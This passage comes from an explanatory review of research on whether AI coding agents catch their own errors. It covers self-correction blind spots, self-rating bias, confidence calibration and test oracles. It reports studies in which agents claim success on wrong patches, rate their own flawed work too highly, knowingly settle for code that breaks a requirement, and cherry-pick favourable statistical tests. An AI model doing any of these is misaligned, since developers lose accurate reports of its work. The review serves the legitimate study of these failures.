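Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the correct answer despite the error. Suppose a model recovers from 50% of errors in the user's message and from 18% of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 18/50, or 64%. A blind spot of zero means that the model recovers equally often in both cases.

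Across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer, the average was 64.5%. The benchmark has three parts: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with a planted mistake, and 448 harder solutions with a mistake that a model actually made. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer. The middle column gives the results when the experimenter added "Wait" after the error.

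| | Error in own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 62% |

Larger commercial models had the problem too. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected nearly every trivial error from the user but only 43% of those in its own reply.

A model with a large blind spot would not necessarily catch most of its errors without it, because the blind spot is measured as a ratio. On the harder mathematics, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it recovered from only 18% of the errors even when they appeared to come from the user.

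### What brings the ability out

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word carries no information about the error, so Tsui concludes that the models already had the ability to correct it. That seems right for these cases. Its value as a remedy is less certain. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the figure does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, which was the main problem in 2023.

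Tsui blames the blind spot on training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely show a writer going wrong and turning back. Tsui counted words that often mark such a turn, such as "Wait", "But" and "However". In the common training sets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none. In two large sets that reasoning models had generated, the medians were 30 and 170. (A *reasoning model* is one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.)

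To test the explanation, Tsui retrained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the school mathematics problems, the model's recovery rate for errors in its own replies rose from 2% to 36%. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model had probably learned a habit of rechecking its work rather than better arithmetic. A small part of the shrinkage came from the model's recovery rate for the user's errors falling from 65% to 56%, which narrowed the gap between the two rates.

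Tsui also changed a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that represent each position in the text, while leaving the text and training unchanged. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of the error in both versions of each problem and averaged the difference. This gave a direction that reflects whose turn in the conversation contains the error. Tsui then gave Llama-3.1-8B errors in its own reply and shifted its activations along that direction, towards the state they would have had if the user had made the error. Recoveries in school mathematics rose from 2% to 26%. A random shift of the same size left them at 2%, and a shift in the opposite direction reduced them to zero.

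This is good evidence that the apparent source of an error can itself suppress correction, at least in the two small models Tsui examined this way. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found much the same by a different method. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word, labeled as a user message, tool output or an entry in the system's memory. They measured how often the model explicitly named and rejected the claim. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these labels raised that rate significantly, and the best label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

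Telling a model to distrust itself worked badly. Qwen2.5-72B flagged the false claim in 17% of cases when simply told to audit its reasoning, but in only 3% when warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors. When the claim appeared as a memory entry, the model flagged it in 70% of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that a general warning spreads the model's attention over everything it has written, while an outside message gives it one statement to reject. If so, prompts like "Make no mistakes", which Luu set out to test, are unlikely to achieve much.

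Each comparison in the study used only 30 problems, none of them about code, and the effect on final answers was small. Models often worked out the right number without mentioning the wrong one. If a coding agent fixed an error this way, the user would still get correct software, but the agent's report would leave out the error.

In Tsui's tests, reasoning models, which now run most leading coding agents, had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning they recovered slightly more often from their own errors than from the user's. Yet these models still submit wrong patches and report success. One reason for the discrepancy may be that Tsui's test measures whether a model changes course while still writing, whereas an agent usually judges work it has already finished.

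### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this second situation on code. They took tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests, and kept those that a weaker model had failed to solve. A model received the relevant files, wrote a patch in a single attempt and rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The project's tests then determined whether the patch was right.

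The model rated the patch in one of three settings. In the first, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second, the patch was in the model's previous turn, and the user asked for a rating in a follow-up. In the third, the model wrote the patch and the rating in the same reply.

The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. This means that out of 100 pairs of one right and one wrong patch, the model rated the wrong patch higher in about 1, 8 and 11 pairs, respectively.

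The model became worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones because it inflated its ratings mainly for the wrong ones. A developer who asks an agent at the end of a session whether its patch is correct therefore gets the least reliable answer when the patch is wrong.

Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. When Khullar and colleagues collected security risk ratings in new conversations, the average moved by about half a point out of ten at most, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared only when the model had written the patch itself in an earlier turn of the same conversation. When the experimenters put another model's patch in that turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A team that tests its reviewing prompt on a fixed collection of other people's patches could therefore miss the bias entirely.

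In the security ratings, giving models a larger budget for reasoning before they answered only sometimes weakened the bias. This is evidence that longer reasoning alone may not remove the problem. It also shows that a model with a small blind spot in Tsui's test can still rate finished work unfairly.

The remedy that follows is easy, since it only requires opening a new conversation. But there are reasons not to expect 0.99 in practice. The model was given the relevant files and made one attempt, whereas a real agent may work for hours and leave a much larger patch. The paper is also inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave the ratings. And reviewers with fresh context often give ratings that are too high overall.

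A smaller study found less benefit from reviewing in a fresh session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing twice in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%, because the second review mostly added false alarms.

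Song worked alone and had to discard one set of results because it lacked reliable records, so the comparison is weak. The comparison also used planted errors, which may not trigger the bias that Khullar and colleagues found in models judging their own work. Every kind of review found fewer than 30% of the errors.

### Errors that nobody planted

Experimenters know where planted errors are and can put the same one in two places, but these errors may be easier to notice than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models to notice and correct errors that the researchers had inserted into worked solutions. On small Sudoku puzzles, one of the trained models, Qwen2.5, recognized 94% of inserted errors but 8% of the errors made by a copy of the same model trained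 only on correct solutions.

The inserted errors were not obviously unrealistic. In a parallel experiment on multiplication, the researchers' program could reproduce more than 95% of the models' natural errors digit for digit, and recognition still dropped. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's own errors depend on the context that led to them, which random insertion does not recreate. They think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts and is rewarded for right answers, has taught self-correction more successfully. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites another experiment whose results are consistent with these findings.

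Tsui also tested models on natural errors, which is the most direct check on the case for self-checking. Tsui took mistakes that small models had made on mathematics and factual questions and left uncorrected, then showed each one to the model that had made it, this time as part of a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected about 14 of 130 factual errors and 6 of 138 mathematical ones.

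These errors are the clearest cases of unused ability, since the model failed to correct them in its own reply but corrected them when they appeared in the user's message. The remaining 89% to 96% of natural errors are harder to interpret. The model may have lacked the knowledge to fix them, in which case no prompt would have helped. Or it may have had the knowledge but failed to use it even when the error was in the user's message. Adding "Wait", asking the model to look for bugs or rewarding it for finding faults might have worked on some of those. The planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the formula measures the gap relative to what the model can fix in the user's message.

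Tsui therefore calls the 4.3% to 10.8% a lower bound on unused ability and says that the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. Both points are fair, but a new conversation revealed at most about one in nine of the natural errors, whereas the headline figure alone would lead a reader to expect it to reveal most of an agent's mistakes. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and no tools, so a modern agent could do considerably better.

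The best evidence from real coding work fits neither explanation neatly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, 2026) studied 400 runs by agents built on four open reasoning models. Of the 188 runs that ended in a wrong patch, they traced 127 to a false belief the agent had stated in its reasoning. They then replayed each run until just before submission, told the agent the correct fact and asked it to revise the patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 attempts (89.0%).

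So the agents could write the correct code once they were given the correction. This does not show that they could have found the mistake themselves, because the researchers had identified the false belief by working backwards from failed tests. Even then, only 11.5% of the corrections made the whole patch pass. The rest often failed because the patch contained other defects.

In many of these cases, the agent could have looked up the missing fact. One agent added a function to check the settings for a database cache and believed the program would call it automatically. The existing code called such functions only for the top-level sections of the settings file, so the new check never ran and the program accepted settings that it should have rejected. Neither reflecting on the patch nor changing the label would reliably have revealed this. A reviewer had to open the file that loads the settings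 and follow what it does.

Agents do recover from false beliefs when they meet contrary evidence. One agent assumed that a library treated version 5.4 as equal to version 5.4.0, and corrected the assumption when a check it had written failed. This is self-correction in the ordinary sense, but new information from outside the model prompted it.

An agent could in principle verify everything it believes, but a reviewer that reported every false belief would make the few that matter hard to find. Wang and colleagues counted an average of 191 checkable claims in each run, and at least 9.6% of them were false. Most of these did no harm. False claims also appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, and in the failed runs only about one false claim in 26 led to a defect.

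### Why a misread request survives

Among the claims that Wang and colleagues checked, 13.5% of those about the existing code were false, compared with 5.5% of those about what the task required. Agents may misread less detailed requests more often, because the benchmark's task descriptions spell out the required behaviour in detail, unlike a request to add refunds for unused days.

Suppose someone gives the same model the refund code and the original request in a new conversation. The model would not be biased toward the patch as its own work, but it may well make the same assumption about the day of cancellation, because it is reading the same words. Tsui's formula would then give a blind spot of zero for this error, as it does for any error the model cannot correct even in the user's message.

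Starting a new conversation can even make a misreading harder to catch. If the user had mentioned the company's convention an hour earlier, the original conversation would contain it, but the new one might not. Song's fresh sessions received the finished work and a standard checklist, but not the user's request. This keeps the author's reasoning from influencing the reviewer, but without the request, the reviewer cannot tell whether the author misread it.

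Agents have a better chance of catching an error when the request states the requirement and the agent considered an approach that meets it, then settled for one that does not. Wang and Zhang (2026) studied this failure in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*. In one task, the agent had to write a method that repairs a record's failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that were already good. It first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields. Then it switched to merging everything, which could overwrite good fields, and noted that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The patch failed two of 69 tests.

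Ordinary review does little to correct such decisions, because the agent still has the same reasons for making them. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6-Luna solved 44.25% unaided. With each of three established self-correction methods, including one that checks the work against each requirement in turn, it solved between 44.25% and 46.24%.

Wang and Zhang tried a less direct approach, just before the agent started to write code:

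1. A message that claims to come from the project's maintainers says that they may revise the task description. It asks where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and why.
2. The agent, now in the position of an adviser, lists these places. It does not have to call any of them a mistake.
3. A second message admits that the first did not come from the maintainers and says that the task has not changed. It asks the agent to list alternatives for each choice and plan how to check them against the description.
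4. The agent carries out the checks, settles each choice and finishes the task.

This raised the success rate to 50.22%. In the example, the agent reported that its choice broke a strict reading of the requirement, went back to its first plan and passed all 69 tests. The adviser's role seems to have been essential, because in a single run without it, where the message only asked the same question, the agent solved 43.4% of the tasks, the same share as with no intervention.

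This is the most encouraging result so far for advocates of self-checking. Asking the question differently, without giving the agent new facts about the task, led it to correct errors that ordinary review had not fixed. The gain is modest, since about nine in ten of the tasks the agent had failed remained unsolved. The method also has to be used before the agent writes the code, so it prevents errors more than it finds them in finished work.

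A question about the agent's choices could have helped with the refund only indirectly. If the agent had noticed that "unused" has two meanings, the question might have led it to say so, and the user could then have asked the billing manager.

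## Whether an agent's stated confidence separates right work from wrong

A reviewer in a new conversation is free of the bias toward its own work, but it can still judge poorly. A team can use its ratings to decide which patches to read only if wrong patches tend to get lower ratings than correct ones.

### Ratings before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks that require changes to an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and the benchmark's tests determined which patches were right. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could explore the project but had read-only access, so it could not see the test results.

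The researchers collected estimates at three stages. Before the work, the rating agent saw only the task and the project. During the work, it read the run up to the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch, already applied to the project. For the finished patch, they also tried a second prompt that told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
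|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average rating before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average rating of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average rating after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted success rates at least twice their actual ones. A team could correct for that by lowering every rating, but it could not correct the AUROC values, which are close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. The AUROC estimates are also imprecise because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. For ratings of finished patches, the 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. The ratings could therefore be no better than chance or moderately useful, but the true AUROC is very unlikely to be high.

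For all three models, the ratings made before any patch existed separated right work from wrong slightly better than the ratings made afterward. None of the differences is statistically significant (the intervals for the early ratings are 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude). Still, one would expect a reviewer to do clearly better after seeing the work, and none of the models did.

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the rating agent gave a 45% chance of success. It said the main risk was that nobody could know the setting's exact name in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without an outside reference. After seeing the patch, the reviewer gave it 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.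 The reviewer still had no outside reference, so reading the patch could not have removed the risk.

Confidence ratings made during the work usually fell as the runs went on, but they fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. Confidence dropped for 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Claude's average went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, below its actual success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points against 38 in failed ones. A team that stopped runs when the rating dropped would therefore discard good and bad work alike. Gemini was a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the runs, but that figure is based on only 22 successes.

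### Asking for bugs instead of approval

The bug-hunting prompt, a form of adversarial review, worked well on a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The agent had to make search results include a particular identifier, and its patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in this one-line change because it matched how the code handled similar identifiers. The adversarial reviewer found that a later function, which builds the response, would leave out the new field. It was 25% confident in the patch, which failed. The reviewer could find the error from the code alone, as advocates of self-checking would predict.

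When most patches fail, a reviewer that lowers all its ratings will be better calibrated, even if it is no better at telling right patches from wrong ones. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the adversarial prompt lowered ratings for right patches and for wrong ones.

For GPT, the adversarial review prompt lowered confidence ratings by 11 points on right patches and 12 on wrong ones, so it made the model no better at telling the two apart. A standard statistical correction, which maps each rating to the success rate observed at that level, cut the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for adversarial review.

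For the other two models, the adversarial prompt seems to have helped separate right patches from wrong ones. Gemini's ratings fell by 5 points on right patches and 18 on wrong ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Both differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). Adversarial review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23, which is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so it is worth using even if the benefit is uncertain. But a lower rating doesn't prove that the reviewer has found an error.

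### What a 70% cutoff lets through

In the study, ordinary reviewers rated 72% of the failing patches at 70% or higher, compared with 45% under adversarial review. If a team merged every patch with such a rating and had a person read only the rest, it would merge those failing patches unread.

Most of the accepted patches would also be wrong. The three models together produced 84 right patches and 216 wrong ones, so 28% were right. Ordinary review would accept about 156 of the wrong patches. Even if it also accepted every right one, only 35% of the accepted patches would be right. Adversarial review would accept about 97 wrong patches, so at most 46% of the patches it accepted would be right.

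A stricter confidence cutoff would not help much, because with an AUROC near 0.5, raising the cutoff removes right and wrong patches in similar proportions. Gemini's ratings clustered near 100%, which left hardly any room for a higher cutoff, and only about 20% of the patches with such ratings were right.

Most teams give agents easier work than this. If 90 of 100 patches were right and the ordinary reviewer still passed 72% of the wrong ones, about seven of the ten wrong patches would be merged unread. The team would have fewer errors mainly because its agent was right more often, and the ratings would have helped little.

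The reviewers rarely underrated successful work. Across all models and prompts, only 11% of ratings for successful tasks were below 30%, while 62% of ratings for failed tasks were 70% or higher. A very low rating is therefore a reason to check the work, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

### When failure costs money

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". Every model was still overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not. More capable models gave better predictions only in the Claude family.

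The researchers then offered the models paid contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it could decline at no cost. Each model received nine contracts in a row and saw the result of each one it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and one that accepted only the tasks it would solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

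GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at recognizing which tasks it could solve. Its profits rose because it already had some ability to rank the tasks and used it to decline more of the doubtful ones. If it had declined half the contracts at random, it would have earned nothing.

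No model learned fully from its failures, and after failing at half the tasks, all of them still predicted success more than half the time. Their choices were close to rational given their own estimates, which suggests that better estimates would lead to better decisions. This also shows that a model's stated estimates predict what it will do.

A model's stated confidence may predict whether it will commit to an answer better than whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested the open model Gemma 3 27B on short factual questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.55 for predicting whether its answer was right, but about 0.75 for predicting whether it would decline to answer when it had the option. A coding agent's stated confidence could similarly be a better guide to whether it will submit a patch than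 to whether the patch works.

Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, and asked for a confidence estimate after every command. Most models' estimates did not improve as they learned more about each task, contrary to what the researchers expected. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first helped them tell success from failure, but it later rose slowly on tasks they would fail as well. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

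Confidence rose during Sonnet's runs and fell during those that Kaddour and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that Sonnet rated its own work in the same conversation, whereas Kaddour's rating agent read another agent's run. The models and tasks also differed. In both studies, the change in confidence was a poor predictor of how the task would end.

### Why another study found near-perfect ratings

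Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 when a model rated patches in a new conversation. Kaddour and colleagues also used new conversations, but measured only 0.51 to 0.58 with ordinary review. Fresh context cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from the patches the reviewers saw.

Khullar's model wrote each patch in a single attempt, without running anything. Such a patch can fail for crude reasons, such as calling a function that does not exist, and a careful reader will often notice. Kaddour's patches came from agents that worked for up to about 15 minutes and could run commands and respond to errors, which removes many of the crude mistakes. Most of the wrong patches that remain already looked right to the same model, so a second look is least likely to catch them.

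The choice of tasks probably matters as well. Khullar and colleagues used only tasks that the weaker LLaMA-70B had failed, to get more plausible wrong patches. Some of these tasks could still be easy for GPT-5, and others could be far too hard for it to solve in a single attempt. Such a mixture makes a high AUROC easier to get, because AUROC compares patches from different tasks, and a reviewer can rank many pairs correctly just by recognizing which task was harder. On SWE-bench Pro, recognizing hard tasks accounted for an AUROC of at most about 0.64, which is what the models scored before there was a patch to examine.

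Neither study tested this explanation. A direct test would have the same reviewer rate single-attempt patches and agents' finished patches for the same tasks. Until someone runs that test, Kaddour's figures are the better guide for teams that use agents, because those teams receive patches after the agent has fixed every error it noticed.

### Confidence that does not follow ability

Models' confidence ratings can be less reliable on unfamiliar work. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The weaker models overestimated their performance most, as the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts for less competent people. Models were also more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog. In Python and JavaScript, which they handle well, they were well calibrated or underconfident.

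This pattern can arise without a psychological cause. If a model's stated confidence is 80% for every language, it is 50 points overconfident where it gets 30% right and 10 points underconfident where it gets 90% right. The study acknowledges that the effect may be purely statistical. Its correlation tables do not settle whether it is, because they use the gap between two ways of eliciting confidence instead of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Whatever the cause, a team that moves an agent from Python to COBOL should expect more errors and should not expect the agent's confidence ratings to fall enough to reflect them.

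Flat ratings also make progress hard to interpret. Suppose a model's average rating stays at 75% while its success rate rises from 25% to 75%. Its overconfidence disappears, but if its AUROC is still 0.55, its ratings are no more useful for finding the remaining wrong patches. Kaddour's models date from late 2025, and a newer model could look much better calibrated on the same tasks just because it solves more of them.

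*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) still found overconfidence. Agents working on long, specialized tasks predicted their own scores, and on average they guessed too high. More reasoning had virtually no effect on the error. The smallest model was the most overconfident, and the medium and large models were about equal.

Other results are more favorable to using confidence ratings to rank work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that three methods of obtaining confidence from agents all overstated success but were useful for ranking. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that uncertainty measures for code models can separate easy cases from risky ones but are unsafe to read as probabilities. It found no single measure reliable for every task and model, so it advises teams to validate each one on their own work. Kaddour's near-chance results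 on hard tasks support that advice.

Ratings can also be least informative where a warning would matter most. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex answer yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For half of the main runs, they shuffled each column separately, which destroyed any real relationship. The agent still sometimes reported a strong relationship, in some cases because it ran several statistical tests and relied on the most favourable one.

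A supervising agent then read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different repetitions would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between these estimates and the other runs' actual results was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The supervisor was therefore nearly useless at recognizing flukes in the shuffled data, which contained nothing to find. The test measures whether conclusions are stable, and a stable conclusion can still be wrong, but a user who trusted the supervisor would have had little protection against false discoveries.

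### Signals inside the model

Besides the confidence a model states, its uncertainty can be measured by the probability it assigned to each *token*, or piece of text, as it wrote the code. Averaged over a whole program, this probability barely separates right programs from wrong ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeLlama, an older open model, had an average token probability of 0.962 on programs that passed their tests and 0.956 on programs that failed. The gap was wider among the least certain tenth of the tokens, at 0.703 against 0.651. Most of any program is routine text that the model writes with near certainty, so the average mainly reflects that text rather than the few places where the model could have gone wrong.

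In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the activations of three small coding models when the agent chose an action, then trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether the task would succeed. On short command-line, database and Python tasks, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for average token probabilities, even after calibration.

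So a model's activations can contain information about success that its token probabilities lack. The study did not compare the activations with confidence ratings that the model states in words. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the kinds of task the model usually fails rather than to detect when a particular attempt has gone wrong. The method needs access to the model's internals and a collection of past runs with known outcomes. A company that runs an open model could try it, but most customers of commercial agents could not.

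### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, an unsure model should always guess, because only a guess can earn a point. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or fails.

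An agent also scores zero on such a benchmark if it stops to ask for clarification, such as whether the day of cancellation counts as used. If it picked one of the two readings at random, it would be right about half the time. Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore favour agents that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, with a confidence threshold t stated in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

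c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in Barkan's contracts. At t = 0.75 it loses 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9. An agent that is 60% sure of its reading of "unused" should submit the patch at t = 0.5 and ask at the other two thresholds.

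The penalty gives the agent a reason to hold back, but the agent can respond sensibly only if its confidence reflects how likely its work is to be right. In Kaddour's study, Gemini's average confidence in its patches was 77%, but only 22% of them were right. At a threshold of 0.75, it would have submitted many of them, and submitting all of them would have lost it about two points per patch.

The argument explains why agents submit guesses better than it explains why their ratings are poor. A model could guess every time and still give a confidence of 40% when asked. Training may distort the ratings too. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning. But a badly calibrated model can still tend to rate its right answers above its wrong ones.

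*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers an explanation that applies more directly to subtle errors. It tested a coding agent on tasks in business-management software, and the agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. In one case, the agent invented a rule requiring damaged LED boards to be stored in the fridge. The software returned an error when the agent used a wrong field name, but not when it broke a company policy. The paper suggests that coding agents learn during training to treat a task as finished once the code runs, because running code gives them their clearest feedback. No experiment in the paper isolates this cause, but it fits the refund agent, whose code ran perfectly.

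### Paying for accurate confidence

If training contributes to the problem, a different reward might reduce it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model states a probability q with each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalizes the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it always says 100%, it earns 1 when right and loses 1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. If it says 60%, it averages 0.36, which is the most it can get. More generally, a model that is right with probability p does best by reporting p, and then earns p² on average. It therefore gains both from being honest about its accuracy and from becoming more accurate.

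The choice of penalty can affect whether a model keeps trying to answer correctly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also tested a logarithmic penalty, which likewise favours honest probabilities, on a toy task in which the model had to predict the next in a series of choices. The model learned to give an invalid answer almost every time and rate it at 0%, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. At low success rates, the logarithmic penalty for an honest attempt outweighs the point the model might win, so a deliberately invalid answer rated at 0% scores higher. With the Brier score, the model kept trying and was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

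*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extended this kind of reward to tasks with many steps. After each action, the agent stated its chance of eventually completing the task, and the training compared that number with the outcome. The experiments used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in simulated households, text adventures and an online shop, so they provide little direct evidence about coding. When the researcher trained the model on recorded runs, the AUROC of its confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

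Part of that gain came from the tendency of long runs to fail. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79 to 0.86. After the researcher removed the influence of both, the trained model still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained one scored about 0.5. The training had therefore taught the model to predict success from more than how long it had been working.

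In the simulated household, the researcher also trained the agent while it was acting and separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines: knowing which tasks are likely to fail, and knowing which of several attempts at the same task will fail. The agent learned much more of the first ability, and could often tell from its first step which tasks it would fail. This would help a team decide which tasks to give to a person, but would be less help in finding which of two finished patches for the same task is wrong.

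A similar reward for coding agents would need a record of which patches were right, and the obvious way to build one is to check whether each patch passed its tests. The refund patch passed every test the agent wrote, so it would be recorded as right. Training on that record would teach the agent to be more confident the next time it made the same mistake.

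## What tests and proofs let through

To detect an error, a test needs an input that triggers it and a correct expected result. The refund agent's test had such an input, but its expected result was wrong.

### Where the expected result comes from

The *test oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding a trustworthy source of expected results. It is easy to solve for a sorting program, since anyone can see whether a list is in order, but hard for the refund, because the right figure depends on a rule that is in neither the code nor the request.

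*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats a misreading shared by code and tests as a correlated failure, because both are wrong on the same inputs. For a customer who cancels on day d, the company owes 31 − d dollars, but the agent's code and tests both use 30 − d. Every test would pass, even if the agent tested all 30 days.

Writing the tests first does not solve this. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that wrote tests and then revised its code in response to them. Most of the agent's failed programs passed the tests it had written but failed the ones the researchers had held back.

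Models write somewhat better tests when they have not seen the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that models had written for short Python tasks, then had models write tests for them. Tests written before any code exposed 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no apparent difference. The models were mostly small, and the researchers kept only the hardest fault for each task, so leading models would probably score higher.

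A test writer who saw only the refund request might read "unused" differently from the agent. Its test would then expect $21, and the agent's code would fail it. The failure would show that the request can be read two ways, but a person would still have to say which reading is right.

Models can make some use of a rule once they have it. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) gave five models a plain statement of the business requirement behind each of ten real bugs, without the code. The models' test oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test, but the results varied widely. The pilot was small, and the researchers had worked out each requirement from the bug fix, so the models were given the kind of rule that the refund agent lacked.

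Wrong tests can also last a long time. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* took 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests enforced the fault: they passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. This is partly because the model worked from the code alone and revised each test until it passed, as many test generators do.

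After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. If the billing manager noticed the missing dollar and someone corrected the formula, the agent's old test would fail. The next agent to see that failure might put the error back.

### What agents check for themselves

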